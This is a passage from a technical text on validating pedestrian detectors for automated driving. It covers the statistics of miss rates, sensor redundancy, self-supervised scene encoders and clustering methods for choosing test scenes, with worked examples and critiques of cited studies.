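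*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for the likely injury. Its metric simplifies the one in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, whose factors for detection time and collision overlap heavily. The new metric also scores lane detection. Each object's weight is its criticality multiplied by its severity, both between 0 and 1.

For vehicles, criticality depends partly on time to collision and falls from almost 1 at one second to almost 0 at four seconds. A pedestrian can turn in any direction, so the metric assigns full criticality within the distance the person could walk in four seconds, about 5 to 6 metres. Severity comes from a statistical model of real accidents, which gives a 30-year-old struck at 50 km/h a 3% chance of dying and a 70-year-old 19%. The final object score counts the worst object sixteen times and the next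 worst four times, so that one dangerous miss still has a large effect on the score when there are many easy detections.

That is a sensible way to rank detectors, but the factors of sixteen and four are design choices, and nobody can convert a safety score of 0.8, for example, into collisions per kilometre. A validation target requires a count of events, which weighted scores do not provide.

Feifel still counts missed pedestrians, but only those who are clearly visible and within braking distance, which is 24 metres at 30 km/h. When setting the confidence thresholds, he also ignores false positives that are badly placed boxes around real people. Under these changes, the best of four versions of his detector on the usual "reasonable" subset stayed first, but the other three reversed order. The version with the highest miss rate on that subset, 10.9%, had the second lowest on the new measure,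 at 1.56%.

The winner's score was 0.13%, which is lower than the data can support. The test set contains only 416 clearly visible pedestrians within 24 metres, so a single miss gives a miss rate of 0.24%. Even if a detector found all 416, the test would show, at 95% confidence, only that its miss rate is below about 0.7%.

For the running example, a count like Feifel's is the most useful. The company records an encounter as missed if the detector has not found a clearly visible pedestrian in the path by the time the car is 48 metres away. It can then use the braking and injury scores to decide which misses to investigate first.

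### How many encounters

If the true miss rate is p, the probability of n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives the number of encounters the company needs at 95% confidence:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Miss rate to rule out | Encounters needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If the company allows one miss, the first figure rises from 299 to 473.

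If the detector missed none of 1,000 encounters, the company could claim a miss rate below 0.3%, which is 30 times its limit. If it missed ten, the observed rate would be 1%, but the company could claim only that the true rate was below about 1.7%. The evidence is weaker for any single part of the ODD. If 200 of the encounters took place at night and the detector missed none of them, the company could claim only a night-time miss rate below 1.5%.

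These figures assume that people have labelled every encounter correctly. Automatic labels can stretch a small human-labelled sample, but they need a different calculation.

### Why 30,000 frames count as about 1,100

The company's 30,000 labelled frames would be just enough to support a rate of 0.01% if they were independent. But frames from the same encounter are nearly identical, so if the detector misses one it will probably miss the next. Kaul and colleagues describe a vehicle directly ahead that one system missed for 38 frames in a row, and another that went undetected for about 16 seconds. At ten frames per second, the second case is about 160 missed frames but only one failure.

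Survey statisticians correct for this with a design effect, the factor by which grouping shrinks the effective size of a sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of frames per encounter, and ρ is the correlation between frames of the same encounter. ρ is 0 if those frames are no more alike than frames from different encounters, and 1 if they always give the same result. With m = 30 and an invented ρ of 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.9 = 27.1. The 30,000 frames therefore provide as much evidence as 30,000 / 27.1, or about 1,100, independent frames. If the detector missed none of them, the company could claim a frame-level miss rate below roughly 0.27%, rather than the 0.01% it could claim if all 30,000 were independent.

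Another reason to count encounters is that the company cannot estimate ρ if the detector misses nothing in the test, because every frame then has the same result.

Encounters can be correlated too. Suppose the 1,000 come from 50 drives with 20 encounters each, and that encounters on the same drive have a correlation of 0.05 because they share the weather, the neighbourhood and the state of the camera lens. The design effect is 1.95, so the 1,000 encounters provide as much evidence as about 513 independent ones, which raises the claim from 0.3% to nearly 0.6%. A company that wants more evidence should therefore spread its labelling budget over many drives.

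### Dividing the target among sensors

The company needs about 30,000 encounters and has 1,000. ISO 21448 describes a way to reduce the number needed if the car has redundant channels, such as a camera and a lidar, each with its own network. The car then fails to detect a pedestrian only if both channels miss the pedestrian.

Suppose the camera and lidar channels each miss 1 encounter in 1,000. If the misses are independent, they both miss the same encounter 1 time in 1,000,000. The company could support that figure by testing each channel on about 3,000 encounters, whereas testing the pair directly would take about 3 million. But if the lidar also misses one tenth of the pedestrians that the camera misses, the rate at which both miss is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

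Researchers disagree about how often different sensors miss the same things. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) maintains that some pairs of sensors have completely uncorrelated errors. Its example is radar, which works in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, and cameras, which can fail in bad weather but aren't confused by metal objects. The paper relies on such pairs because it estimates that validation without them would take more than a billion hours of recorded driving.

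*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives a counterexample. Radar and lidar software both sometimes struggle to separate a stationary object from the background, so both may miss it at once. Using sensors that work on different principles reduces such common causes of failure but does not eliminate them. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) found correlated errors between separate neural networks, even when they used different sources of data. However, its experiments did not cover sensors as different as camera, radar and lidar.

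The second position is more convincing in the case of pedestrians. Even if the sensors have different weaknesses in bad weather, a parked van can hide a child from all of them, and both networks may miss wheelchair users if they learned from recordings that contain few of them.

Betschinske and colleagues describe statistical models that allow for shared errors, but the company still has to measure how many errors are shared. To show at 95% confidence that the lidar shares less than a tenth of the camera's misses, the company needs 29 pedestrians that the camera missed, and the lidar must have detected all of them. At one camera miss per 1,000 encounters, collecting 29 takes about 29,000 encounters, almost as many as it would take to test the joint rate of 1 in 10,000 directly. The company could collect them faster by driving in difficult conditions, but the sensors may share more of their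 misses there.

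## Learning a representation of driving scenes without labels

The company in the running example has 1,000 labelled encounters and needs about 30,000. Its cars record far more driving than people can label, so it has to decide which recordings are worth labelling and which repeat others. Both decisions require a measure of how similar two scenes are. An encoder, the network that turns a scene into an embedding, can learn to provide this measure from unlabelled recordings.

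### Why comparing pixels fails

The simplest measure of the distance between two images subtracts one from the other pixel by pixel, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. In an invented example, a strip of eight pixels from a night image shows a road with a brightness of 10 and a pedestrian in a pale coat, who fills the third and fourth pixels at a brightness of 200. If the pedestrian moves two pixels to the right, four pixels change by 190 each, and the distance is 380. If the pedestrian vanishes, only two pixels change, and the distance is 269. The original image is therefore closer to an image of an empty road than to one of the same pedestrian a moment later.

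Most current image encoders are vision transformers. They cut an image into square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels wide, and compute an embedding for each patch that also draws on the other patches. A separate embedding, the class token, summarises the whole image. Engineers usually compare two embeddings u and v by their cosine similarity:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The encoder's training determines whether two scenes with a high value are alike in ways that matter for safety.

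### Three ways to train an encoder

Self-supervised learning replaces human labels with a task whose answers come from the recordings themselves. In contrastive learning, the training software makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours. These alterations are called augmentations. The two copies form a positive pair, and other images serve as negatives. The usual loss function is InfoNCE:

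L = −ln [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)) ]

Here s₊ is the similarity between the two copies, sₖ is the similarity between the first copy and the k-th negative, and τ is the temperature, a constant. Suppose τ is 0.1, the copies have a similarity of 0.8, and two negatives have similarities of 0.6 and 0.1. The three exponentials are 2,981, 403 and 2.7, so the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the copies had a similarity of 0.6 and the closer negative 0.8, the loss would be 2.13. Training therefore makes the copies' representations more similar to each other and less similar to those of other images. The low temperature gives close negatives much more weight, so the one at 0.6 counts about 150 times as much as the one at 0.1.

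In driving recordings, two frames from the same encounter are nearly identical, but if both land in the same training batch, the loss pushes their representations apart. The company can avoid this by drawing at most one frame per encounter into each batch.

Masked reconstruction hides part of an image and trains the network to fill it in. Some methods predict the missing pixels and minimize the average squared error. A network can reduce that error a good deal by predicting asphalt and foliage accurately. Methods in the JEPA family instead predict the embeddings of the hidden patches, which a second encoder computes from the full image. This objective has a trivial solution in which every patch gets the same embedding and every prediction is perfect. *Mask What Matters* (Lang, Braun and Valada, 2026) guards against it with a penalty that grows when the predicted embeddings vary too little.

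Self-distillation uses two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. Each receives a different view of the same image, and training adjusts the student until its output matches the teacher's. The teacher's parameters are a slow-moving average of the student's:

teacher ← m × teacher + (1 − m) × student

with m just below 1. No negatives are needed. The best-known models of this kind are the DINO series. According to *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026), DINOv2 added masked prediction and a larger, curated dataset, while DINOv3 enlarged the model and the data again and introduced "Gram anchoring", a technique that yields smoother patch features. DINOv3 learned from 1.7 billion images. Siméoni and colleagues report in *DINOv3* (2026) that it beats specialised models on a broad range of tasks without further tuning.

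### Results on driving images

DINOv3 is now a common starting point in driving research. *S2Planner* (2026) builds a route planner on its features, and *DriveZero* (2026) merges it with three other vision models into a single driving encoder, using only raw images. This work shows that the features are useful for driving, but not that they are useful for sorting test scenes.

Lang and his co-authors at Bosch and the University of Freiburg compared several encoders on public driving data. They froze each encoder and trained small output layers for segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel) and depth estimation. They also used the embeddings to track objects from frame to frame and counted how often the tracker confused one object with another.

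| Encoder | Training method | Segmentation overlap (higher is better) | Depth error | Identity switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, base | Contrastive, images and captions | 54.7% | 5.15 m | 14,098 |
| VideoMAE, base | Masked pixels | 42.1% | 8.01 m | 14,208 |
| V-JEPA, large | Masked embeddings | 68.2% | 4.58 m | 12,002 |
| DINOv2, large | Self-distillation | 69.3% | 3.57 m | 10,283 |
| DINOv3, large | Self-distillation | 72.0% | 4.10 m | 9,877 |
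| V-JEPA4A, base | Masked embeddings, driving video | 64.6% | 4.52 m | 9,134 |
| V-JEPA4A, large, DINOv3 as teacher | Masked embeddings, driving video | 73.2% | 3.75 m | 9,018 |

Most methods choose the hidden patches at random, but pedestrians and cyclists fill only a few patches, so a network can do well by modelling the background. V-JEPA4A, the paper's own model, estimates which parts of the image move independently of the camera and hides those parts less often, which leaves the network more context about road users. With everything else unchanged, this raised the base model's segmentation score from 48.4% to 64.6%. The score averages over all classes, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from pedestrians. The method probably helps little with people standing still at the kerb, because it relies on movement.

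The paper's headline result is that V-JEPA4A made 25% fewer identity switches than the original V-JEPA, which used smaller images and different training data. The reduction is about 9% when V-JEPA4A is compared with a version of itself that used random masking. The base model was trained on only about 220 hours of driving video, so a company could plausibly train a useful model on its own recordings. The best version needed more resources than this suggests, because it relied on DINOv3 as its teacher.

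No encoder in the table performed best on all three tests, and small changes in settings affected the results. When Lang and colleagues hid 50% of the patches rather than 60%, segmentation improved to 73.1% but the depth error rose to 5.70 metres. None of the tests measured whether scenes with similar embeddings pose similar risks, so the company needs its own test for that.

### Encoding traffic as a graph

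An image encoder has to infer from pixels which car is following which and whose paths will cross. If these relations are already known, an encoder can use them directly. *Self Supervised Clustering of Traffic Scenes using Graph Representations* (Zipfl, Jarosch and Zöllner, 2022) represents each road user as a node that stores its type and speed. Edges connect road users in the same lane, in parallel lanes, or in lanes that cross or merge, and record the distance along the lane. The graph leaves out absolute positions, so queues at different junctions can have similar graphs.

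The encoder is a graph neural network. In each of two rounds, every node collects a message from each of its neighbours and updates its own numbers. The network then combines all the nodes into a single embedding. Training uses triplets: a scene, an altered copy in which some road users have slightly different positions and speeds, and another scene picked at random. The loss is

L = max(d₊ − d₋ + M, 0)

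where d₊ is the distance from the scene to its copy, d₋ is the distance to the random scene, and M is a margin, here 0.5. The loss reaches zero once the random scene is at least 0.5 further away than the copy.

The 2022 study used 2,842 scenes of a single roundabout, filmed by drone, and reduced each to two numbers. A clustering algorithm found 75 groups, which the researchers judged by eye. One group contained lines of cars following each other. Another contained scenes with a parked vehicle, although nothing in the data marked it as parked. Some groups had no pattern that a person could recognise. Many scenes in a group were also consecutive moments of the same recording, which any reasonable encoder would group together.

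A year later, Zipfl, Jarosch and Zöllner (2023), in *Traffic Scene Similarity*, extended the method to 9,306 scenes from six sites in Germany and the United States, with 12 numbers per scene. On held-out scenes, the altered copy was closer than the random scene 99.3% of the time. This is an easy test. The average distance was 0.44 to the copy and 2.93 to the random scene, so a typical triplet already had zero loss and contributed nothing more to training. A more informative test would check whether the encoder separates a pedestrian stepping out in front of a car from one crossing behind it.

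The researchers also trained a small network to recover facts about each scene from its embedding. It estimated the number of cars to within 0.77 on average, in scenes that averaged about eight cars, and mean speed to within 0.64 m/s. It did much worse on relations between parallel lanes, where the average error of 0.22 per car was nearly as large as the average value, 0.24. The embedding is therefore probably unreliable for finding dangerous lane changes.

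For 25 clusters, the study reports a silhouette score of 0.617. This score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a scene's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score of 1 is ideal, and 0 means that the clusters overlap. But the researchers first compressed the 12 numbers to two with a method that favours compact groups, so the score partly reflects the compression.

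An encoder learns little from comparing random scenes because most of them are obviously different. Wurst (2024), in *Domain Knowledge Guided Representation Learning for Traffic Scenarios*, instead uses expert knowledge to define which scenarios are similar. Two of his three methods find recorded scenarios with similar graphs and train the encoder to place them close together. The third generates similar scenarios using rules that an expert has chosen. He found that this guidance improved both clustering and the detection of unfamiliar scenarios.

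The company could use a graph encoder to distinguish crossings at junctions from crossings in the middle of a block, but not dark coats from pale ones or clean lenses from dirty ones, because the graph contains no image. A graph built from the car's own detections would also leave out any pedestrians the detector had missed. The Karlsruhe studies avoided this problem because they had a drone's view of every road user.

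### A separate encoder or the detector's own features

The company could also take its embeddings from an intermediate layer of the detector under test. These embeddings show which images the detector represents similarly. If it represents a pedestrian in front of a hedge almost exactly as it represents the hedge alone, the embeddings of the two images will be close together, which is useful to know when looking for failures.

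The same property makes the detector's features a poor independent check. A pedestrian the detector misses may leave hardly any trace in them, so the scene is grouped with empty roads, where nobody would look for it. An encoder such as DINOv3, trained by a different team on different data, is more likely to separate that scene from the empty roads, although the two networks can still share errors. But it may also respond to differences that don't affect the detector, such as the style of the buildings, and so waste some of the labelling budget on them.

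The separate encoder is the better default for choosing what to test, since the choice shouldn't depend on the network being tested. The detector's features are more useful afterwards, for diagnosing failures. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure in models that answer questions about images. In the first, the model's internal features do not contain the needed information in a readable form. In the second, they do, but the model still answers wrongly. A detector can plausibly fail in both ways. More varied training images might help with the first kind, while the second points to a problem in the output layers or the confidence threshold.

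### Turning internal features into evidence

A safety assessor would learn more from a detector's features if they corresponded to things people can name, so Feifel designed a detector that marks heads, torsos, arms and legs as well as drawing boxes. Each body part is represented by a concept vector, which is a point in the embedding space. The network assigns an image location to a body part if the location's embedding is close enough to that point. Extra terms in the loss pull each body part's embeddings towards its vector and push the background away. An earlier version learned four pedestrian prototypes without body-part labels. It separated people from background, but it was hard to say how the prototypes differed.

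He compared the concept-based detector with an ordinary one that also marks body parts. The miss rates below are for nearby, clearly visible pedestrians. MDLA and HRNet are alternative networks for extracting features.

| Measure | Ordinary detector | Concept-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score, synthetic images | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Miss rate, synthetic images, MDLA | 2.71% | 2.44% |
| Miss rate, synthetic images, HRNet | 3.24% | 3.38% |
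| Miss rate, trained on synthetic and tested on real images | 11.74% | 9.98% |

The features are clearly better organised, but the effect on detection is mixed. Feifel writes that the new detector is better on every detection measure, but the HRNet row contradicts this. The gain on real images is more encouraging. The miss rate fell to 3.09% when he added unlabelled real images to the training, but the ordinary detector achieved 0.24% when trained on labelled ones.

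He also tested whether body parts and background lie at different distances from the concept vectors, and found a statistically significant difference for all four parts. This difference was almost guaranteed, because he included only locations that the network had classified correctly, and the network classifies locations by their closeness to a concept vector. The test therefore left out missed pedestrians, whose embeddings lie too far away. The method also needs body-part labels for training, works on single frames, and has no step that assembles the parts into a person. Shifting the colours of the images lowered the strictest measure of cluster quality by 0.11, on a scale from −1 to 1.

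Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*, leaves the detector as it is. She attaches a simple linear model to one of its layers and trains it on a few labelled examples to find a concept such as "eye". The model's weights then serve as the embedding of that concept. She puts these models to three uses:

- checking that the network represents relevant concepts, ignores irrelevant ones such as body size, and places related concepts close together;
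- building a readable approximation of the network's internal logic for people to inspect;
- monitoring rules such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle" while the detector runs.

The third is the most practical for the company. If the concept model finds eyes where the detector reports nobody, the software can flag the frame without a human label. Schwalbe reports that such monitoring uncovered a substantial number of errors. Monitoring can't help with a pedestrian whose features have disappeared from the layer, or with someone whose face is turned away, unless there are rules for other body parts. The concept model may also raise a false alarm when the detector is right. A linear model can show that a layer contains information about legs, but this doesn't show that the detector uses it to find people.

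Both approaches are therefore better for explaining and finding errors than for bounding the error rate. An assessor could accept clear separation between body parts as supporting evidence that the network has learned something sensible, but the company would still need its 30,000 encounters.

### How augmentations can erase a safety factor

Contrastive learning and self-distillation train the encoder to give two altered copies of an input the same embedding, so it learns to ignore whatever the augmentations change. In the InfoNCE example, suppose one copy is much darker, and an encoder sensitive to brightness gives the pair a similarity of 0.6 instead of 0.8. The loss rises from 0.13 to 0.70, and training then lowers it by making the embedding less sensitive to brightness.

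The encoder may still partly distinguish night from day, because night images differ in their headlights, reflections and noise as well as their brightness. But it will represent daytime and nighttime crossings as more similar than before. If the company then labels one example from each group of similar scenes, it may pick a daytime crossing and wrongly assume that it has covered the night.

Other augmentations can do similar damage. A tight crop can cut the pedestrian out of one copy, which trains the encoder to ignore whether the person is there. Mirroring images trains it to ignore which side of the road traffic uses. In the 2022 graph study, random position shifts had a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, and one moved a car from beside another vehicle to in front of it. A shift of that size could also move a pedestrian from the kerb into the lane.

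A driving system benefits from ignoring many changes in appearance, but people who select tests need to see them. Lang and his co-authors see an advantage in predicting embeddings because it lets an encoder disregard shadows and weather. *The Constant Eye* (2026) uses a frozen DINOv3 as a "domain-invariant interface" to help a planner cope with changes in appearance. An encoder that works well for driving may therefore not suit test selection.

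### Testing an encoder before use

The company can check an encoder on its 1,000 labelled encounters if it knows the light, the weather and the pedestrian's position in each. It should set pass marks beforehand.

The company can begin by using software to retrieve each encounter's nearest neighbours, the ten most similar encounters from other drives. The software excludes encounters from the same drive because the encoder could otherwise pass by recognising the street. Suppose 200 of the encounters took place at night. If nine of the ten neighbours of a typical night encounter are also at night, the encoder distinguishes night from day. If only two are, it does no better than chance. The company repeats this for rain, partly hidden pedestrians and people seen from the side. A person also looks through a sample of the results for similarities that no attribute describes.

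Next, the company should check whether a linear probe, a classifier that only weights the numbers in the embedding and adds them up, can predict each attribute. *What, Where, and How* (2026) uses linear probes because a more complex classifier would add abilities of its own and could make an embedding look better than it is. The company should train the probe on some drives and test it on others. It should also measure accuracy separately for day and night and average the two, since a probe that always predicted "day" would be right 80% of the time.

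An encoder can do well on a probe that separates night from day and still place night scenes among day scenes. The probe can pick out one direction among hundreds in the embedding, but similarity depends on all of them. For clustering, the neighbour check therefore matters more than the probe.

The hardest check concerns small and hidden pedestrians. Theodoridis, Mohandas and their co-authors used a driving simulator to produce images that differed in only one property, such as whether a pedestrian was present. They then trained linear probes on the internal features of six small vision-language models. The probes could detect a pedestrian's presence, but orientation was at best implicit in the spatial layout of the features. Even presence quickly became harder to detect as distance increased. Orientation matters because detectors miss more pedestrians seen from the side, and an embedding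 that loses orientation cannot group those pedestrians together.

Evidence from medicine suggests that whole-image embeddings are especially risky. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (Muthyala, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether linear probes could tell chest X-rays with tiny changes from the originals. Probes given the class token, which summarizes the whole image, scored between 0.500 and 0.524 for each of five models, including DINOv3, where 0.5 is chance. Probes given only the patches that overlapped the change scored close to 1.

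Street scenes differ from X-rays, and a pedestrian usually stands out more than those alterations did, but the sizes are comparable. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall fills 0.19% of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel frame, the same share as the median lung nodule in one of the study's datasets. If the encoder first shrinks the frame to 224 by 224 pixels, that pedestrian is about 5 pixels wide and 21 tall, narrower than a single patch.

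The company can run the same kind of test with simulated pairs. It renders a crossing with and without a pedestrian at several distances, then repeats this with a parked car hiding the pedestrian's lower body. For each pair, it measures how far the embedding moves and compares this with the movement between two consecutive frames of an empty road. If removing a pedestrian at 48 metres moves the embedding by 0.02 and ordinary frame-to-frame variation moves it by 0.05 (both figures are invented), the encoder effectively fails to represent that pedestrian.

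An encoder that fails this way may still be usable on smaller areas of the image. Muthyala and colleagues recovered the lost signal by using patches from a known region. The company doesn't know where the pedestrians are in unlabelled recordings, though, and using the detector to find them would leave out those it misses. The company could instead divide the parts of the image showing the road ahead and the pavements into overlapping tiles and embed each one at full resolution. This takes more computing, but a distant pedestrian then fills a reasonable part of at least one tile.

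The company doesn't have to rely on the encoder for attributes that the car already records. The clock and the position of the sun show whether it was night, and the wiper setting roughly indicates rain. The company can store these attributes alongside the embedding and sort day and night recordings separately, so that no encoder can merge them.

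## Clustering scenes and recognising new ones

An encoder that places similar encounters close together still gives the company only a long list of embeddings. Clustering divides them into groups, so a person can look at a few recordings from each group instead of watching every one. Novelty detection picks out recordings unlike any the company already has.

### From recordings to named groups

The usual procedure has six steps:

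1. Cut the recordings into units. The running example uses encounters, while many traffic studies use windows of two or three seconds.
2. Compute one embedding per unit, usually by averaging the frame embeddings or taking the largest value of each number over time. An average can hide a short event. If a pedestrian emerges from behind a van in the last 3 of 30 frames, those frames contribute only a tenth of it.
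3. Reduce the number of dimensions if there are so many that noise blurs the groups or the computation becomes too slow.
4. Run a clustering algorithm.
5. Check whether the groups are compact, stable and related to anything that matters for safety.
6. Name the groups. A person looks at members near the centre, at the edge and at random, then writes a description such as "crossing from the right at night". Groups without an obvious theme should stay unnamed.

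UMAP, a popular method, plots the data in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close, but it can stretch or shrink the gaps between groups. It is therefore safer to cluster the original embeddings and use the UMAP plot only for inspection.

### How the algorithms form groups

In k-means, the engineer chooses the number of groups, k, and the software places k centres at random. It assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until the centres stop moving.

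Suppose each embedding is a single number and six encounters have the values 1, 2, 4, 9, 10 and 11. If the centres start at 1 and 4, the first group gets 1 and 2, and the second gets the rest. The centres move to 1.5 and 8.5. The encounter at 4 is now closer to the first centre, so it switches groups, and the centres settle at 2.3 and 10. Other starting centres can give other groupings, so engineers usually run the algorithm many times and keep the most compact grouping.

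K-means works best when the groups are round and similar in spread. It also forces every encounter into a group. If 20 of 10,000 encounters involve wheelchair users, k-means will probably put them in a large group with other encounters, because splitting a large group often reduces the total squared distance more than giving those 20 their own centre.

Hierarchical clustering starts with every encounter as its own group and merges the two closest groups until one remains. The engineer then cuts the tree of merges at a chosen distance. The result depends on how the software measures the distance between groups. Single linkage uses their two closest members, so a series of recordings from noon through dusk to midnight can form one group, because each step is small. Complete linkage uses the two furthest members, which keeps groups compact but lets one odd member prevent a merge. Average linkage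 uses the mean distance over all pairs of members from the two groups. Wurst considers sensitivity to noise and outliers a main drawback of hierarchical clustering. The method also scales poorly, since 100,000 encounters form about five billion pairs.

Density-based methods such as DBSCAN find crowded regions, where each encounter has at least a set number of neighbours within a set radius. They join crowded regions that touch and leave isolated encounters unassigned. The groups can have any shape, and nobody has to choose how many there are, but one radius has to suit all the data. If the company has little footage of rainy nights, the method may treat all of it as noise. Someone should therefore check the unassigned encounters, because rare hazards are likely to be among them.

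### Choosing the number of groups

The silhouette score needs no labels. An encounter at an average distance of 0.2 from the others in its group and 0.5 from those in the nearest other group scores (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5, or 0.6. The engineer averages the score over all encounters for several values of k and prefers the k with the highest average. The score favours round, compact groups. It also depends on the encoder's distances, so it cannot be used to detect that the encoder separates the wrong things.

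If the company knows an attribute of each encounter, such as day or night, it can compare the groups with that attribute using the adjusted Rand index (ARI). The index counts the pairs of encounters that are together in both groupings:

ARI = (pairs together in both − number expected by chance) / (maximum − number expected by chance)

Each grouping puts some number of pairs together, and the maximum is the average of these two numbers. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

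The ARI can also measure how stable the groups are, without labels. The engineer draws two random samples, each with 80% of the drives, clusters them separately, and computes the ARI on the encounters that both samples contain. After 50 repetitions, the average might be 0.90 for eight groups and 0.55 for twelve (both invented). An average of 0.55 would mean that the twelve groups depend heavily on which drives were sampled. The engineer samples whole drives because encounters from the same drive are similar, and splitting them between samples would make the groups look more stable than they are.

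There may be no single right number of categories. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) sorted three-second windows of traffic into 64, 128 and 253 categories. They used vehicle trajectories from highD, a public dataset filmed by drones over German motorways, rather than images from a car's camera. They measured how mixed each category was by the entropy of the target vehicle's next manoeuvre (keeping its lane, changing left or changing right). An entropy of 0 means that every vehicle in the category does the same thing, and 1.585 means that all three manoeuvres are equally likely.

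| Categories | Average entropy, training data | Average entropy, test data | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.042 | 0.56 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 0.021 | 0.53 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 0.004 | 0.35 | 35,773 |

The last column gives the estimated number of scenarios a dataset needs for a 95% chance of containing every category, plus an unknown one that makes up 0.1% of traffic. Finer categories are purer but need far more data, and they are much less pure on test data than on training data. An entropy of 0.35 is roughly that of a category in which 93% of vehicles did one thing and 7% another. Roßberg and colleagues conclude that there is still no reliable metric for the best number of categories.

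The number of groups the company chooses can depend on their use. A few dozen are enough for an overview that people can read, while several hundred may be better for spreading a labelling budget.

### When the groups follow the camera

Suppose the company clusters its 1,000 labelled encounters into two groups, hoping to separate partly hidden pedestrians from clearly visible ones. The numbers in this example are invented.

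| Encounters | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Older camera model | 590 | 10 |
| Newer camera model | 10 | 390 |
| Pedestrian partly hidden | 120 | 80 |
| Pedestrian clearly visible | 480 | 320 |

The encoder's output reflects the colours and sharpness of the two cameras' images. The groups have an ARI of 0.92 with camera model and 0.00 with visibility, and 20% of the pedestrians in each group are partly hidden. The company would not detect this problem from a good silhouette score or by resampling, because the difference between the cameras is real and appears in every sample.

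An engineer would notice this by tabulating the groups against everything the car records, including camera model, vehicle, software version, city and date. Looking at the images would also help, since both groups would contain the same mix of crossings in slightly different colours. To confirm that the camera is responsible, the company could mount both cameras on one car, record the same encounters with each, and check whether the two recordings of one pedestrian fall into different groups.

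The simplest remedy is to cluster the recordings from each camera separately. Another is to subtract each camera's average embedding before clustering, but if the cars with the newer camera do most of the night driving, this also removes part of the difference between night and day. The company should still keep the camera model as an attribute, because the detector may perform worse with one of the cameras.

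### Using known manoeuvres to find unknown ones

Labels for some kinds of scenario can help group the others. Balasubramanian, Wurst and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Traffic Scenario Clustering by Iterative Optimisation of Self-Supervised Networks*, using 4,480 scenarios from highD. These were also vehicle trajectories, which the researchers drew as bird's-eye grids of occupied and free space, four per scenario. Each scenario belonged to one of seven manoeuvres, such as a car cutting in from the right. The method received labels for four manoeuvres and had to separate the other three.

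The network first learned to put four shuffled grids back in order, choosing from 24 possible orders. This required no labels because the true order was already known. The researchers then trained the network's last layers on the four labelled manoeuvres. Finally, a random forest of 500 decision trees sorted the unlabelled scenarios by their embeddings. Scenarios that took similar paths through the trees counted as similar, and training adjusted the network to put them in the same group. The software built a new forest after each round.

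To score the result, the researchers matched each group to a manoeuvre so that as many scenarios as possible fitted, then calculated the share that did.

| Method | Accuracy on the three unlabelled manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| K-means on the grids | 0.391 |
| Autoencoder with hierarchical clustering | 0.520 |
| Full method without the ordering task | 0.537 |
| Full method without labelled scenarios | 0.565 |
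| Full method with a nearest-neighbour similarity | 0.793 |
| Full method with the random forest | 0.810 |

Random guessing among three equally common manoeuvres would score about 0.33, so k-means on the grids was hardly useful. Most of the improvement came from the ordering task and the labels. The random forest, the paper's main novelty, improved on a simpler similarity measure by less than two percentage points.

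One reason may be how the method compares paths. It writes each path as a string of digits, 1 for left and 2 for right, and counts the matching digits. Paths 211 and 212 separate at the last branch, while 111 and 211 separate at the first, yet both pairs have a similarity of two-thirds.

The method was also given the number of manoeuvres, three, in advance. When Balasubramanian and colleagues estimated the number with the silhouette score, they got four. The error is small here, but a company exploring its own recordings would have no true number to compare its estimate with.

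### Comparing networks by how well their features cluster

Engineers can also cluster the features of the network under test. De Candido (2023) argues in *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity* that, among equally accurate networks, engineers should prefer the one whose features form compact groups that match the classes.

He trained ten network designs to predict lane changes from highD. The inputs were again vehicle trajectories, split into 21,854 two-second samples of speeds, accelerations and distances to other vehicles. The seven classes were keeping the lane, and changing left or right within two, four or six seconds.

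The designs were similarly accurate, from 87.3% to 92.5%, but their features clustered very differently. De Candido ran k-means on the features from the layer before the output and compared the clusters with the true classes using the ARI. The features of three designs that process each input signal separately clustered worst, although one of these designs had the second-highest accuracy, 91.3%. In a UMAP plot for another design, imminent left and right lane changes were far apart, while changes more than four seconds away overlapped with lane keeping. This is plausible because a driver who will change lanes in five seconds usually still drives like one who will stay in the lane.

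He then tried to improve the clustering during training, with an extra term in the loss:

loss = classification loss + (α/2) × sum of squared distances from each sample's features to the nearest group centre

After each pass through the data, the software reassigns the samples and moves the centres, as in k-means. The average ARI rose for nine of the ten designs, but accuracy fell for eight, three of them by less than 0.3 percentage points. For two designs, training stopped after 22 passes. Training was set to stop after 20 passes without improvement, so these networks had probably stopped improving almost immediately.

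To recover accuracy, De Candido added a rule that rejects the network's answer unless the nearest group centre belongs to the same class. The table shows four designs, with a distance measure that allows for groups that spread more in some directions than in others. The percentages in brackets are the shares of samples rejected.

| Network design | Ordinary training | K-means-friendly training | Ordinary, with rejection | K-means-friendly, with rejection |
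|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard convolutional | 90.4% | 84.6% | 93.3% (6.3%) | 89.6% (9.1%) |
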